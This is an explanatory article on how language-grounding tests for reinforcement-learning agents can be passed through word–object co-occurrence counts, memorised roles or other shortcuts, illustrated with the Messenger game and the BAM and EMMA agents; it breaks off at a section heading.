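# How agents pass language-grounding tests on word–object statistics without understanding descriptions

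## How a language test can be passed without using the language

Language grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. Artificial intelligence researchers study it with agents, which are programs that perceive some world (a game board, a street, a kitchen through a robot's camera), receive a text about it, and act in it. The text may be an instruction, a question or a page of a manual. A grounding test scores how well the agent acts, and people tend to read a high score as evidence that the agent has connected the text to the world. This inference is risky because the test may contain some regularity that lets the agent choose the right action without making that connection.

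Suppose a household robot is trained to follow the instruction "fetch the red cup" in a thousand simulated rooms and tested in a hundred new ones. By mistake, the program that lays out the rooms always puts the red cup nearest to the robot. The robot fetches the cup in all hundred test rooms. It may have worked out which object the instruction names. It may also fetch red cups whatever it is told, or drive to the nearest object, which it could do without knowing what red or a cup is. If the experimenters move the cup to the back of the room, a robot that drives to the nearest object will fail, but one that always fetches red cups will still pass. To detect the second robot, they have to keep the room the same and ask for the blue bowl.

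### The agent as a policy

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) represents the agent as a policy π(a | o, Z), the probability that it takes action a given the observation o and the set of descriptions Z. An entity is an object or character in the agent's environment, which the agent sees as a symbol or as pixels. A description is any text that says what an entity is, does or looks like, or what to do with it, so an instruction counts. A map, M, takes each description to the entity it describes, but the agent has no access to M and must learn it. Grounding is whatever the agent uses in place of M to link words to entities, and also to properties ("red") or events ("is running away").

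For the robot, Z holds a single sentence, z. Suppose each pair of room and sentence has one right action, a*(o, z), and the score is the share of actions that are right. If the right action in every test room depends only on the room, so that a*(o, z) = f(o) for some function f, then a policy π(a | o) that never receives the sentence can score 100%. An agent with perfect grounding will also score 100%. The score therefore gives no evidence about whether the robot uses the sentence.

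Few tests are as bad as this, but the argument extends to partial regularities. An agent that sees only the room can do no better than to pick, for each observation, the action that is most often right given that observation. Its best possible average score is

B = E_o [ max_a P(a* = a | o) ],

where E_o is the average over the rooms in the test. Put a red cup and a blue bowl in each room, let the sentence name one of them, and assume that nothing but distance hints at which. If the sentence always names the nearer object, B is 1. If it names the nearer object in 70% of rooms, B is 0.7, and if a coin toss decides, B is 0.5. A score of 75% means a good deal in the last case and rather little in the one before it. Real tasks last many steps, and then o has to stand for everything the agent has seen so far, but the reasoning is the same.

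A score reliably above B shows that the text influences the action, but not how. If cups are always on the shelf and bowls on the table, the robot may have learned to drive to the shelf when it receives the word "cup", without looking for a cup. The same calculation with z in place of o gives the ceiling for an agent that reads the sentence but sees nothing. An agent may score above both ceilings by combining text and image in some way, yet still not find the thing the text describes.

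### Shortcuts, counts and priors

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a test because of a regularity in the data, without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which adds that a shortcut fails when conditions change, which is how people usually find one. In the paper's toy example, which resembles the red cup, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate the two classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. As long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the test score can't show which of these rules the network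 learned. The paper describes the intended rule as "in the eye of the beholder", because nothing in the data favours shape over position, even if a designer thinks it obvious that stars are about shape.

A test set that differs systematically from the training set helps show which rule the agent learned. If the position or size of the objects is randomised, one of the candidate rules will fail. Another million rooms from the faulty layout program would not help, because they would all have the red cup in front.

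Animal psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same rule for machines, that nobody should credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule sets the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that a system took a shortcut whenever one would have been enough to pass. Geirhos and colleagues say plainly that neural networks may well acquire the higher abilities.

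In grounding tests, many opportunities for shortcuts come from co-occurrence statistics, the counts of how often a word appears together with an entity, role, scene or action. Suppose each of many rooms comes with a manual that mentions every object in it. Over enough rooms with different contents, a mug will be the only object that is present every time the text contains "mug". An agent can learn the name from these counts without picking anything up. The link it learns is correct, so counting is not a shortcut in every test, but it is one when the test is meant to show that the agent can work out what a description refers to by acting on it and seeing what happens. Whether such a link amounts to understanding is a separate dispute, covered later. Hanjie and colleagues designed their game, Messenger, so that for some entities an agent can't use the counts to work out which word names which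 entity.

The agent may also have had the link from the start. A prior is a link between text and world, or among words, that the agent has before or apart from the learning under test. In the strongest form, the agent is given the map M itself. In one earlier environment that Hanjie and colleagues discuss, an oracle attaches the text about each entity to that entity before the agent sees either. In another, a game called RTFM, the world is a grid of words spelled exactly as they are in the manual, so the agent only has to match strings. A weaker and more common prior comes with a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which represents "mage" and "wizard" as near neighbours. The agent can't tell from this which figure on the screen is the mage, but once it has learned one of the words, it needs little further learning for the other. Machine-learning researchers also use "prior"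 more broadly, for any assumption built into a network's architecture.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The word "grounding" entered this field from a problem about minds, which Harnad (1990) set out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He considered systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or chess moves, but the interpretation is theirs. Harnad asked how it could become intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, who would go from one meaningless string to another. Codebreakers manage something similar, but they already have a first language and know a lot about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn a first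 language this way. He proposed tying elementary names to features that the system picks out through its senses, then using those names in descriptions to define other words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first meeting one.

Grounding tests address only part of this problem. Harnad saw it as a problem for theories of cognition, not for AI in general, since an automated dictionary, for example, can do its job without intrinsic meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad targeted only symbolic AI, whereas John Searle's older Chinese Room argument also targeted neural networks. Harnad hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection between names and things.

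Harnad's behavioural criterion carries over. A system passes if it can tell apart, name and describe everything its symbols are about. But experiments cover only a few rooms and cups, and in a world that small a simple rule has a good chance of doing as well as the real ability. Harnad complained of "an irresistible tendency to overinterpret toy task performance", and suggested in a footnote that computers, and the apes in language experiments, should perhaps be trained in "Chinese code" to stop the experimenters from reading meanings into the results.

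### Goodhart's law and the pressure to score

A test score stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. The best-known warning about such measures comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a version of a remark that the British economist Charles Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to guide policy by the quantity of money, each choosing the monetary aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart's own encyclopedia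 entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four ways for this to happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone.
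- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention itself cuts the link, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: someone else, with other goals, works on the proxy. Under a bounty on dead cobras, in the story, people breed cobras.

In a grounding test, the goal is for the agent to use the description, and the score is the proxy. Two pressures act on the score at different times, and the first is training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training strengthens whatever preceded a high reward. In the red-cup rooms, a robot that reads the description and a robot that drives to the nearest object receive exactly the same reward. This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law fairly well. High scores and comprehension may go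 together among the people the test's designers have in mind, but training searches among policies quite unlike people. The example also fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the metric depends on both the goal and something left out of the model, in this case the layout of the rooms. Once an agent can get full marks from the layout, it has no more reward to gain by reading. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about classification, where the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

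Researchers apply the other pressure, which is regressional, when they compare finished models and keep the one with the best score. Write the score as M = G + X, where G comes from use of the description and X from shortcuts, and suppose that across the candidate models G and X are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_G and σ_X. A model that scores m points above the average then has an expected G only m·σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_X²) points above the average. If σ_X is twice σ_G, a model that scores ten points above the average has an expected G only two points above the average. Assuming independence is probably optimistic, because a shortcut removes the incentive to learn anything else.

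The causal and adversarial variants fit less well. A team that adds training rooms with the same layout as the test rooms is intervening on the metric, and a company that wants a place on a leaderboard may behave a little like the cobra breeders. But *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their own data, at a cost, once they know that a statistical model will be used to judge them. The robot in the red-cup rooms has no stake in the test and does not alter its data in this way.

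Goodhart's law also fits poorly for a more basic reason: his monetary relationships had held for years before they broke, whereas scores in the red-cup rooms never depended on understanding the sentences. A three-line program that drives to the nearest object would get a perfect score, even if its programmer had never heard of the test. Goodhart's law helps to explain why agents find this flaw so dependably once training starts, but the flaw is present as soon as the test is made. It comes from how the rooms and sentences are paired, so the remedy has to start with that pairing.

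### Three regularities

Most of the cases that follow depend on one of three such pairings: a word with an entity, an entity with a role, or a scene with a task.

The tally described above pairs words with entities. This matters when an experiment is meant to show that an agent learned names by reading and acting, because the agent may already have gotten the names from the counts.

An entity's role is what it does for or against the agent. If the wolf is the enemy in every game, the agent can learn to avoid wolves by sight, without using the manual's warning to "beware of the wolf." Such an agent may not connect the word to the animal. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to build games in which the wolf is harmless or is the goal, and in which the agent can learn this only from the manual.

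The pairing of scene and task is mostly a problem for robots that learn by imitation. In a given kitchen, the people recording demonstrations nearly always put the bowl in the drawer. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) notes that robot demonstrations often link scenes, instructions and actions like this, so vision-language-action models (robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements) can rely on the link. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses the term "vision shortcut" for one result, in which the image alone is enough to make a policy prefer a particular task. Nobody will notice the shortcut as long as the instruction is the usual one, so the experimenter has to ask for something else that the same kitchen allows, such as putting the bowl on the stove.

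## Messenger: a game in which counting words reveals nothing

In a small enough game, an experimenter can control exactly which words appear with which entities. Hanjie and colleagues did this in Messenger so that, for some of the names, counting how often words and entities appear together would not help an agent learn which entity a name refers to. They could then test whether the agent would learn those names from the results of its actions.

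### The rules

The game takes place on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent is a courier that has to fetch a message and carry it to a goal without running into an enemy. Each game reassigns the roles of message, goal and enemy to a few of twelve entities, which include a plane, a mage, a dog and a queen. An entity always appears as the same arbitrary number. The plane, for instance, is a 2, according to the project's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA* (2021) reproduces. The notes also describe a version for human players that shows the first two letters of each name, such as AI for airplane, which gives them the link between names and symbols that the agent has to learn.

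At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Entities chase the agent, flee from it or stay put, and the agent interacts with one by entering its cell. Under the rules given in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025), reaching the message earns 0.5 points and then reaching the goal earns 1. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with a reward of −1. The agent's own symbol changes once it has the message, so it can see whether it is carrying it.

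The agent has to learn each entity's role from a manual, because the grid doesn't show it. The manual normally has one description per entity, drawn from a pool of 5,316 that crowdworkers wrote. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which builds a benchmark on top of Messenger, notes how much the wording varies. A plane may be called a "jet" or an "airliner", and roles and movements are also phrased in many ways. According to the project's notes, a description sometimes contains nothing useful, so the agent has to deduce the missing role from the others.

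Zhang and colleagues print a three-sentence manual. An approaching ferry is "a deadly adversary", a plane "fleeing from you" has "the classified report", and a researcher who "won't budge" is "a vital goal". To use the manual, the agent needs to know which number on the grid represents each of these, that the classified report is the message, and that an adversary is an enemy. Then it should catch the plane, avoid the ferry, and go to the researcher. If a different manual makes the plane the enemy, an agent that takes the same route loses as soon as it touches the plane. Nguyen and Lee point out that two games can have identical grids but different manuals, and therefore different rewards. An agent that sees only the grid can't do well in both, for the same reason that the robot in the red-cup rooms fails when someone asks for the blue bowl.

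Messenger has three stages. In stage 1, the agent starts in the centre, either with or without the message, and three stationary entities stand two steps away. The agent wins as soon as it touches the right one. An agent that picks an entity at random wins a third of its games.

Stage 2 adds movement. Every training game has one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stays put, but test games allow other combinations, such as two chasers. The manual now mentions movement, but Nguyen and Lee note that the agent can match sentences to entities by name alone.

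In stage 3, names alone no longer identify every entity, because some entities share a symbol. There are five entities and six sentences. In Nguyen and Lee's example, one plane flees with the message while an enemy plane gives chase. One researcher is the goal and stands still, while another is an enemy and comes closer. The fifth entity is a ferry, and the sixth sentence describes a boat that isn't on the grid. Because the two planes look identical, the agent has to watch which one flees.

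### The links that earlier games supplied

Two of Messenger's three authors had already worked on games in which an agent reads about entities. Both games gave the agent part of the connection between the text and the grid.

Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had crowdworkers watch simple video games and describe the things in them, which produced sentences such as "Red scorpion that moves up and down". Each description came already attached to its entity. For a cell that held entity o_i with description z_i, the network learned one vector for the symbol and computed another from the text, then joined the two:

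φ_i = [v_{o_i} ; v_{z_i}].

The agent therefore never had to find out which sentence was about the scorpion, because it already had the map M introduced earlier. In the experiment, text about how things behave still helped agents in an unfamiliar game. After moving from a game of friends and enemies to one about crossing a busy road, a planning network averaged a reward of 0.73 with the descriptions and 0.59 without them.

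*RTFM* (Read to Fight Monsters; Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) does not attach descriptions to the objects they describe. The agent gets a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document that states which monsters belong to which team and which weapons work against which element. If the grid contains a fire goblin, the agent has to find in the document that goblins belong to the Order and that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters, then pick up the fanatical sword before it attacks. Versions of the model with parts removed often missed some of these steps. They tended to pick up an item at random and then attack the correct monster, which won about half the games.

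But the grid in RTFM is made of words, so an agent can find the sentence about goblins by matching strings. This would work just as well if "xqv" replaced "goblin" everywhere in the game.

Messenger removes both kinds of help. The sentences are given together, with none attached to an object, and the symbol 2 has nothing in common with the word "plane". The agent has to learn the connection from experience, either from which words appear in the same games as which symbols or from what happens when it acts.

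### When counts give the names away

Psychologists use the term "cross-situational learning" for learning names from how often words and objects occur together. In the usual set-up, described in *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning*, each trial presents C words and their C objects, drawn from a stock of N, with no hint about which word names which object. Each trial is ambiguous, but the correct pairs recur across trials. In experiments reviewed in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, adults and infants of 12 and 14 months learned names from these statistics alone.

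An idealised version of Messenger shows why this works. It has six entities and uses every possible trio in exactly one game, which makes 20 games. Each manual names the three entities on the grid. The plane appears in 10 games, because there are 10 ways to choose its two companions. It appears with the mage in only 4, because there are 4 choices for the third entity. So the word "plane" appears with the plane's symbol 10 times and with each other symbol 4 times. Each symbol appears with 30 names in all, three in each of its 10 games. "Plane" therefore makes up 10/30, or 1/3, of the names that accompany the plane's symbol, and 4/30, or 2/15, of those that accompany any other symbol.

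If a plane, a mage and an orb only ever appear together, then in 20 games with them, every manual contains all three names and every grid contains all three symbols.

| Idealised training games | "plane" with the plane's symbol | "plane" with each other symbol present |
|---|---|---|
| Six entities, each trio once | 10 times; share 1/3 | 4 times; share 2/15 |
| One trio, 20 times | 20 times; share 1/3 | 20 times; share 1/3 |

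Hanjie and colleagues call games like those in the upper row multi-combination and games like those in the lower row single-combination. There are six ways to pair three names with three symbols, and in the single-combination games all six fit the counts equally well. Playing more of them doesn't rule out any pairing, because every count rises by the same amount.

Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, state the condition in general form for an ideal learner that lists candidate meanings for a word and crosses out any that is absent when the word occurs. Such a learner can succeed even with infinitely many candidates, provided that every wrong one has some chance of being absent. In the six-entity games, each wrong symbol is absent from three-fifths of the games that include the plane. If the trios are drawn at random, five games with the plane leave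 its symbol as the only candidate about 95% of the time. In the single-combination games, the mage's symbol is present whenever the word "plane" is, so the learner can never cross it out.

The counts still show that the words "plane", "mage" and "orb", as a group, belong to these three symbols and not to the other nine. This doesn't help an agent as long as the three entities always appear together. But if a later game contained the plane with two entities from outside the trio, an agent could name the plane by elimination.

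Counting which words occur with which objects can work in settings much messier than a grid with three numbers on it. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 48 young children. They trained a network to give matching representations to words and images that occurred together, then tested it on 60 common objects. The best version picked the right picture out of four 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though, by an automatic rating, only about a tenth of the video frames came with speech that referred to something in view. The result depended on an image encoder already trained on some 1.7 billion pictures from the internet, and encoders trained only on the children's videos did far worse. Still, if counting can work this well in ordinary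 homes, it is a serious rival explanation for success in a much simpler game.

### BAM, a player that counts

To measure how much the counts are worth, Hanjie and colleagues built a baseline called BAM, whose core is a naive Bayes classifier. Given a description z and the set E′ of entities on the grid, BAM picks the entity

BAM(z; E′) = argmax_{e ∈ E′} P(e) ∏_{t ∈ z} P(t | e).

Here t runs over the words of the description. P(e) is how often entity e appears in the training games, and P(t | e) is the share of t among all the words in the manuals of games that contain e. "Naive" refers to multiplying the shares as if the words were independent.

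Suppose the grid shows the plane, the mage and the orb, and the description is "the plane has the classified report". In the idealised games, most of these words make no difference. Every manual mentions one message, one enemy and one goal, so "report" appears equally often with every symbol, whichever entity has the report. Only "plane" distinguishes the candidates, and it favours the plane's symbol over each of the others by 1/3 to 2/15, or 5 to 2. This modest margin is enough because argmax selects the symbol with the largest product. If the three had only ever appeared together, the products would be equal and BAM would have to guess. In a finite sample, chance differences in word counts will break the tie, but they are unrelated to which symbol is the plane.

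BAM makes this match without using the sentence's meaning. After it chooses an entity for each sentence, the rest of the agent learns from reward how to act toward an entity whose sentence mentions a "classified report". BAM may therefore play multi-combination games as well as a more capable agent does. A difference in the single-combination games would show that the other agent learns what the names refer to from something besides the counts.

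### EMMA, a player that learns where to look

Hanjie and colleagues propose an agent called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention). Attention is a standard component of neural networks that computes a weighted average of several inputs and learns which ones to weight most heavily. EMMA uses it to select the sentence in the manual that goes with each entity.

1. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, turns each word of a description into a vector t_i that also reflects the surrounding words. BERT's weights stay fixed while EMMA trains.
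2. EMMA condenses each description z into two vectors, a key k_z = Σ_i α_i W_k t_i + b_k and a value v_z = Σ_i β_i W_v t_i + b_v. The weights α and β each add up to one, and the network learns them separately. The key can therefore draw mainly on "plane", while the value draws mainly on "classified report".
3. Each symbol on the grid has a vector of its own, random at the start, from which EMMA computes a query q_e.
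4. EMMA compares the entity's query with the key of every sentence and mixes the values accordingly: x_e = Σ_z γ_z v_z, where γ = softmax(q_e · k_z / √d). The softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and d is the length of the vectors.
5. EMMA puts x_e into the cell where the entity stands. A convolutional network then reads the three most recent grids, so that movement is visible, and outputs a probability for each of the five actions.

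If training goes well, the query for the symbol 2 matches the key of whichever sentence mentions the plane. The plane's cell then holds a vector that effectively represents "message", so the later layers only have to learn to approach messages and avoid enemies, and they can apply that policy to any entity. Because no step contains the map M, the network has to learn a substitute for it in the queries and keys, using only the rewards.

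The design does assume that each entity has its own sentence. This is a prior in the broad machine-learning sense, and it matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard Transformer with no mechanism for finding that sentence to predict how Messenger games unfold. It did hardly better than a model that received no text.

### How reward breaks the tie

The plane, the mage and the orb always appear together, but we can reasonably assume that the agent has learned the role phrases elsewhere. The same roles occur in every game, and Messenger mixes single- and multi-combination games in training, with a default of three multi-combination games for every single-combination one, according to the project's notes. In one game's manual, the plane has the classified report, the mage is an enemy and the orb is the goal. The agent walks into the 2 and receives 0.5 points. Only the message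 gives 0.5, and the manual assigns the message to the plane, so the 2 must be the plane. This leaves two of the six possible pairings. The agent is now carrying the message, so its next contact earns 1 point if it has reached the orb and −1 if it has reached the mage. Either result identifies both remaining objects.

An agent that didn't yet know the role phrases could still make progress by comparing games. If the plane and the mage swap roles between two games and the orb keeps its role, the symbol whose reward stays the same represents the orb.

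EMMA doesn't reason like this explicitly. At first, the query for the 2 gives roughly equal weight to all three sentences, so each entity's vector is nearly the same blend of message, enemy and goal, and the agent does about as well as chance. When the weight on the plane's sentence happens to be slightly higher, the agent chooses slightly better, and training strengthens that weighting. A wrong link doesn't help in this way, because each role in stages 1 and 2 belongs to only one entity. An agent that reads the mage's sentence as a description of the plane is therefore wrong about the plane in every game.

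This is still statistical learning. The agent relies on how names, role phrases and rewards occur together, and the rewards distinguish between pairings of names and symbols that would otherwise be equally likely. The agent doesn't have to collect the rewards itself, since Zhang and colleagues train their models on recordings of other players' games that include the rewards.

From stage 2 onwards, an agent can also learn names without any reward. If the manual describes the plane as fleeing, and only one symbol on the grid is moving away, an agent that knows the word "fleeing" can identify the plane by watching. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented creature, the Ziff. Someone who reads that the Ziff is chasing the player, then watches a video of the game, can probably tell which figure it is. Counting which names and symbols are present would miss this clue, because it ignores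 what the symbols do. So the single-combination games rule out learning from presence alone. Stage 1, where everything stands still, is the only stage in which the agent has to touch something (or see what happened to someone who did) to tell the three apart.

### Roles that change between training and test

An agent could also win without the names if it remembered each entity's usual role, like the agent that avoids wolves by sight. Messenger guards against this by changing the roles between training and test. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023) reports that in both RTFM and Messenger, no entity has a role in the test that it had in training. Nguyen and Lee describe a looser rule, under which at least one entity in a test game has a role it never had in training.

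Under the strict rule, an agent that relies on remembered roles does worse than one that guesses. In stage 1, it would walk up to an entity that carried the message in training but never does in the test. It would therefore lose every game in which it starts without the message, while random choice wins a third of them. Under the looser rule, it could still win some games because some remembered roles would remain correct. Under either rule, a low test score could also mean that the agent read the manual but had trouble with new wording or a new mixture of movements, so identifying the shortcut also requires the training score.

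Holding some roles back from training exposes agents that guess roles from symbols, but it also makes this shortcut more rewarding to learn. If the mage is never the goal in the training games, its symbol alone rules out one of three roles, and an agent that ignores the text can guess the mage's role correctly at least half the time. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning* argues that agents pick up such spurious correlations when they blend symbol and text into one learned representation. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar gap in their training data, where the mage is never immobile, though their models must still treat identity and movement as independent.

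### The prior that remains

EMMA starts with no links between words and symbols, but it still has a weaker prior from BERT, the links among words. Once rewards have taught EMMA that the symbol 2 goes with "plane", a manual that says "airliner" will probably lead it to the same symbol. Some of Messenger's test manuals use synonyms and paraphrases that the training manuals lack. Nguyen and Lee give the example of "researcher" becoming "scholar". An agent that handles this change has shown that it can attach a symbol to a group of words that BERT already treats as related.

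Narasimhan and colleagues did the opposite. They gave their agent every description already attached to its entity, but its text encoder started from random weights and learned the words entirely from rewards. They also tried pretrained word vectors, which performed the same or worse. Neither experiment tests an agent that has to learn both how words relate to each other and what they refer to.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, remove both priors, though in a model that predicts text instead of playing a game. They train small language models from random weights on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what is happening in the room. A book in the notes and the spoken word "book" get unrelated codes, much as the plane and its name do in Messenger. The test measures surprisal, the negative logarithm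 of the probability the model gives a word. Wu and colleagues subtract the surprisal of the spoken word "book" when the notes mention a book from its surprisal when they mention some other object. A positive difference, averaged over 100 nouns and many contexts, means that mentioning an object in the notes makes its spoken name easier to predict. The differences were positive for Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. But books and the word "book" often occur together in these transcripts, so the counts that Messenger's single-combination games neutralise are still available. Wu and colleagues therefore compared their models with those counts separately, and found that simple co-occurrence did not fully explain the effect.

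## What agents learned in Messenger

Hanjie and colleagues trained each model on 44 games and tested it on 32 others. A game is one assignment of roles to entities. Forty of the training games were multi-combination, and drew on six entities such as the plane and the queen. The other four were single-combination, in which the dog, bird and fish always appeared together, as did the mage, sword and orb. Each model started on stage 1 and continued training on the later stages, because EMMA couldn't learn stage 2 from scratch.

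The table gives the percentage of games each model won, averaged over three training runs. Besides BAM and EMMA, it includes txt2π, which Zhong and colleagues built for RTFM and Hanjie and colleagues adapted to Messenger. The oracle is a version of EMMA that receives the map M, which identifies the sentence that describes each entity.

| Model | Stage 1 training: multi / single | Stage 2 training: multi / single | Stage 1 test | Stage 2 test | Stage 3 test |
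|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 97 / 51 | 85 / 22 | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| txt2π | 98 / 99 | 95 / 94 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| EMMA | 88 / 87 | 96 / 95 | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Oracle | 97 / 96 | 96 / 94 | 97 | 87 | 80 |

In the multi-combination training games, BAM matched more than 99% of the descriptions to the right entity, and on stage 1 it won more of these games than EMMA did. In the single-combination games it had to guess. An agent that picks entities at random wins a third of its games on stage 1 and a sixth on stage 2, where it has to choose the message (one chance in three) and then the goal (one in two). BAM won 22% of the single-combination games on stage 2, which is close to chance. It won 51% on stage 1, well above chance, perhaps because there were only four such games and it could remember something about each.

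EMMA won 95% of the games and txt2π won 94% of them, but txt2π's test scores suggest that it had learned something other than the names. EMMA's win rate alone therefore doesn't show that EMMA learned the names by acting.

### Winning by recognising the game

An agent that moves at random, with the same step limit, wins 7.8% of stage 1 games and 2.1% of stage 2 games, while txt2π won 2.5% and 0.3% on the test games. A model that had simply failed to understand the manual should do about as well as chance, so txt2π was probably going to the wrong entities consistently.

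The way Hanjie and colleagues chose the test games explains how this could happen. No entity is the message or the goal in a test game if it had that role in training, so remembered roles mislead the agent. (The rule doesn't cover enemies.)

An agent could win 98% of the training games from memory, even though the same entities have different roles in different games. The six entities in the multi-combination games form 20 trios, and the single-combination games add two more. If all 22 trios occur in training, there are on average two games for each. An agent that recognises the trio then only has to work out which of the two games it is playing, and almost any difference between their manuals would be enough. It can then act on the roles it remembers. Such an agent would beat the ceiling B for agents that see only the grid, but it uses the manual only to identify a game it has played before,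 which doesn't help in a new one. Hanjie and colleagues conclude that the models that failed on the test games had overfitted to the role assignments in training.

Another model tested in Messenger, G-ID, has nothing to read. Instead of the manual, it receives a complete list of which symbol has which role, so it doesn't need to learn any names. G-ID won 89% of stage 1 training games but only 18% of the test games, which is worse than picking an entity at random. It didn't learn to apply a role to an entity that had never had that role in training. A poor test score in Messenger is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to connect words with entities, because a model given no words can fail in the same way.

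EMMA avoids this problem partly because of its architecture. The layers that choose the move receive a vector computed from the manual instead of the entity's symbol, so they can identify the entity only if the vector carries information about its name. It probably carries little, since EMMA learned to give the most weight to words like "enemy" when computing the vector. G-ID's layers receive the symbols directly and can memorize a role for each one.

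### What EMMA did learn

The best evidence that EMMA learned names comes from its attention weights. Hanjie and colleagues gave the trained model twelve descriptions at once, one for each entity, and recorded how much weight each entity's query put on each description. Every query put most of its weight on the matching description, including the queries for the dog, bird, fish, mage, sword and orb, whose names an agent can't learn by counting which words and symbols appear together. Remembering roles wouldn't produce this pattern either. EMMA must have learned these links from rewards, its only training signal, with BERT's help on the wording.

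The test scores are consistent with this. On stage 2, EMMA won 85% of test games and the oracle won 87%, so not knowing the map in advance barely lowered EMMA's win rate. Expert human players won 98%, 98% and 84% of games on the three stages. Their version of the game gave them the names, so their scores, like the oracle's, measure how hard the game is for a player who already knows the names.

On stage 3, EMMA won only 22% of training games and 10% of test games, so generalisation was not its main problem there. EMMA computes each query from the symbol alone, so the two identical planes in a stage 3 game get the same query and the same blend of the two sentences. The later layers would have to use the planes' movements to match each sentence in the blend to its plane. The oracle, which receives the right sentence for each plane, won 80%.

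### Changes to the manual

Hanjie and colleagues also changed the manuals of the stage 2 test games without retraining the models. Adding a sentence about an absent entity lowered EMMA's win rate only from 85% to 78% and BAM's from 41% to 36%. Deleting a random sentence instead lowered them to 33% and 17%. A person who reads that the plane has the message and the mage is the enemy can infer that the orb is the goal, but EMMA evidently can't do this reliably. Its attention weights always add up to one, so an entity without a sentence still receives a blend of the sentences about the others, and the policy may treat that entity as a second enemy or a second message.

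In the third change, the manuals used names for the entities that had never occurred in training. EMMA won 75% of these games and BAM won 8.5%. The models also represent words differently, so this gap is not clear evidence that names learned by acting are more robust than names learned by counting. BAM counts exact words. If "airliner" never occurred in training, BAM has no useful count for it, and the rest of the sentence gives little hint of which entity it describes. EMMA can fall back on BERT's links between synonyms, and it would have this advantage even if it had learned every name by counting.

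A fairer comparison would give BAM the same help, perhaps by assigning a new word the counts of its nearest neighbours in BERT. Another option would be to split EMMA's synonym score by entity, to check whether EMMA handles new names for the mage as well as it handles new names for the plane. The published score includes neither the comparison nor the split. Hanjie and colleagues do, however, report that a pretrained language model was "critical for success", because the manuals refer to each entity in so many ways.

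A further experiment tested negation. In a quarter of the games, one sentence such as "the mage is an enemy" became "the mage is not the message", so the agent had to deduce the mage's role from the other two sentences. After training on such games, EMMA won 67% of test games on stage 1 and 59% on stage 2. The standard deviations over three runs were 29 and 33 points, so the runs must have differed widely. For example, win rates of 85%, 85% and 31% would give roughly the stage 1 mean and standard deviation.

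Even the averages are hard to interpret, because the other three-quarters of the games had ordinary manuals. A model that won 85% of the ordinary games and lost every game with a negated sentence would score 64%, so EMMA could have gotten its test scores without learning anything about the word "not". In stage 2 training it won 88% of games, so it must have won at least half of the negated ones, but it could have done that by remembering the roles.

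### Hiding the entity's identity

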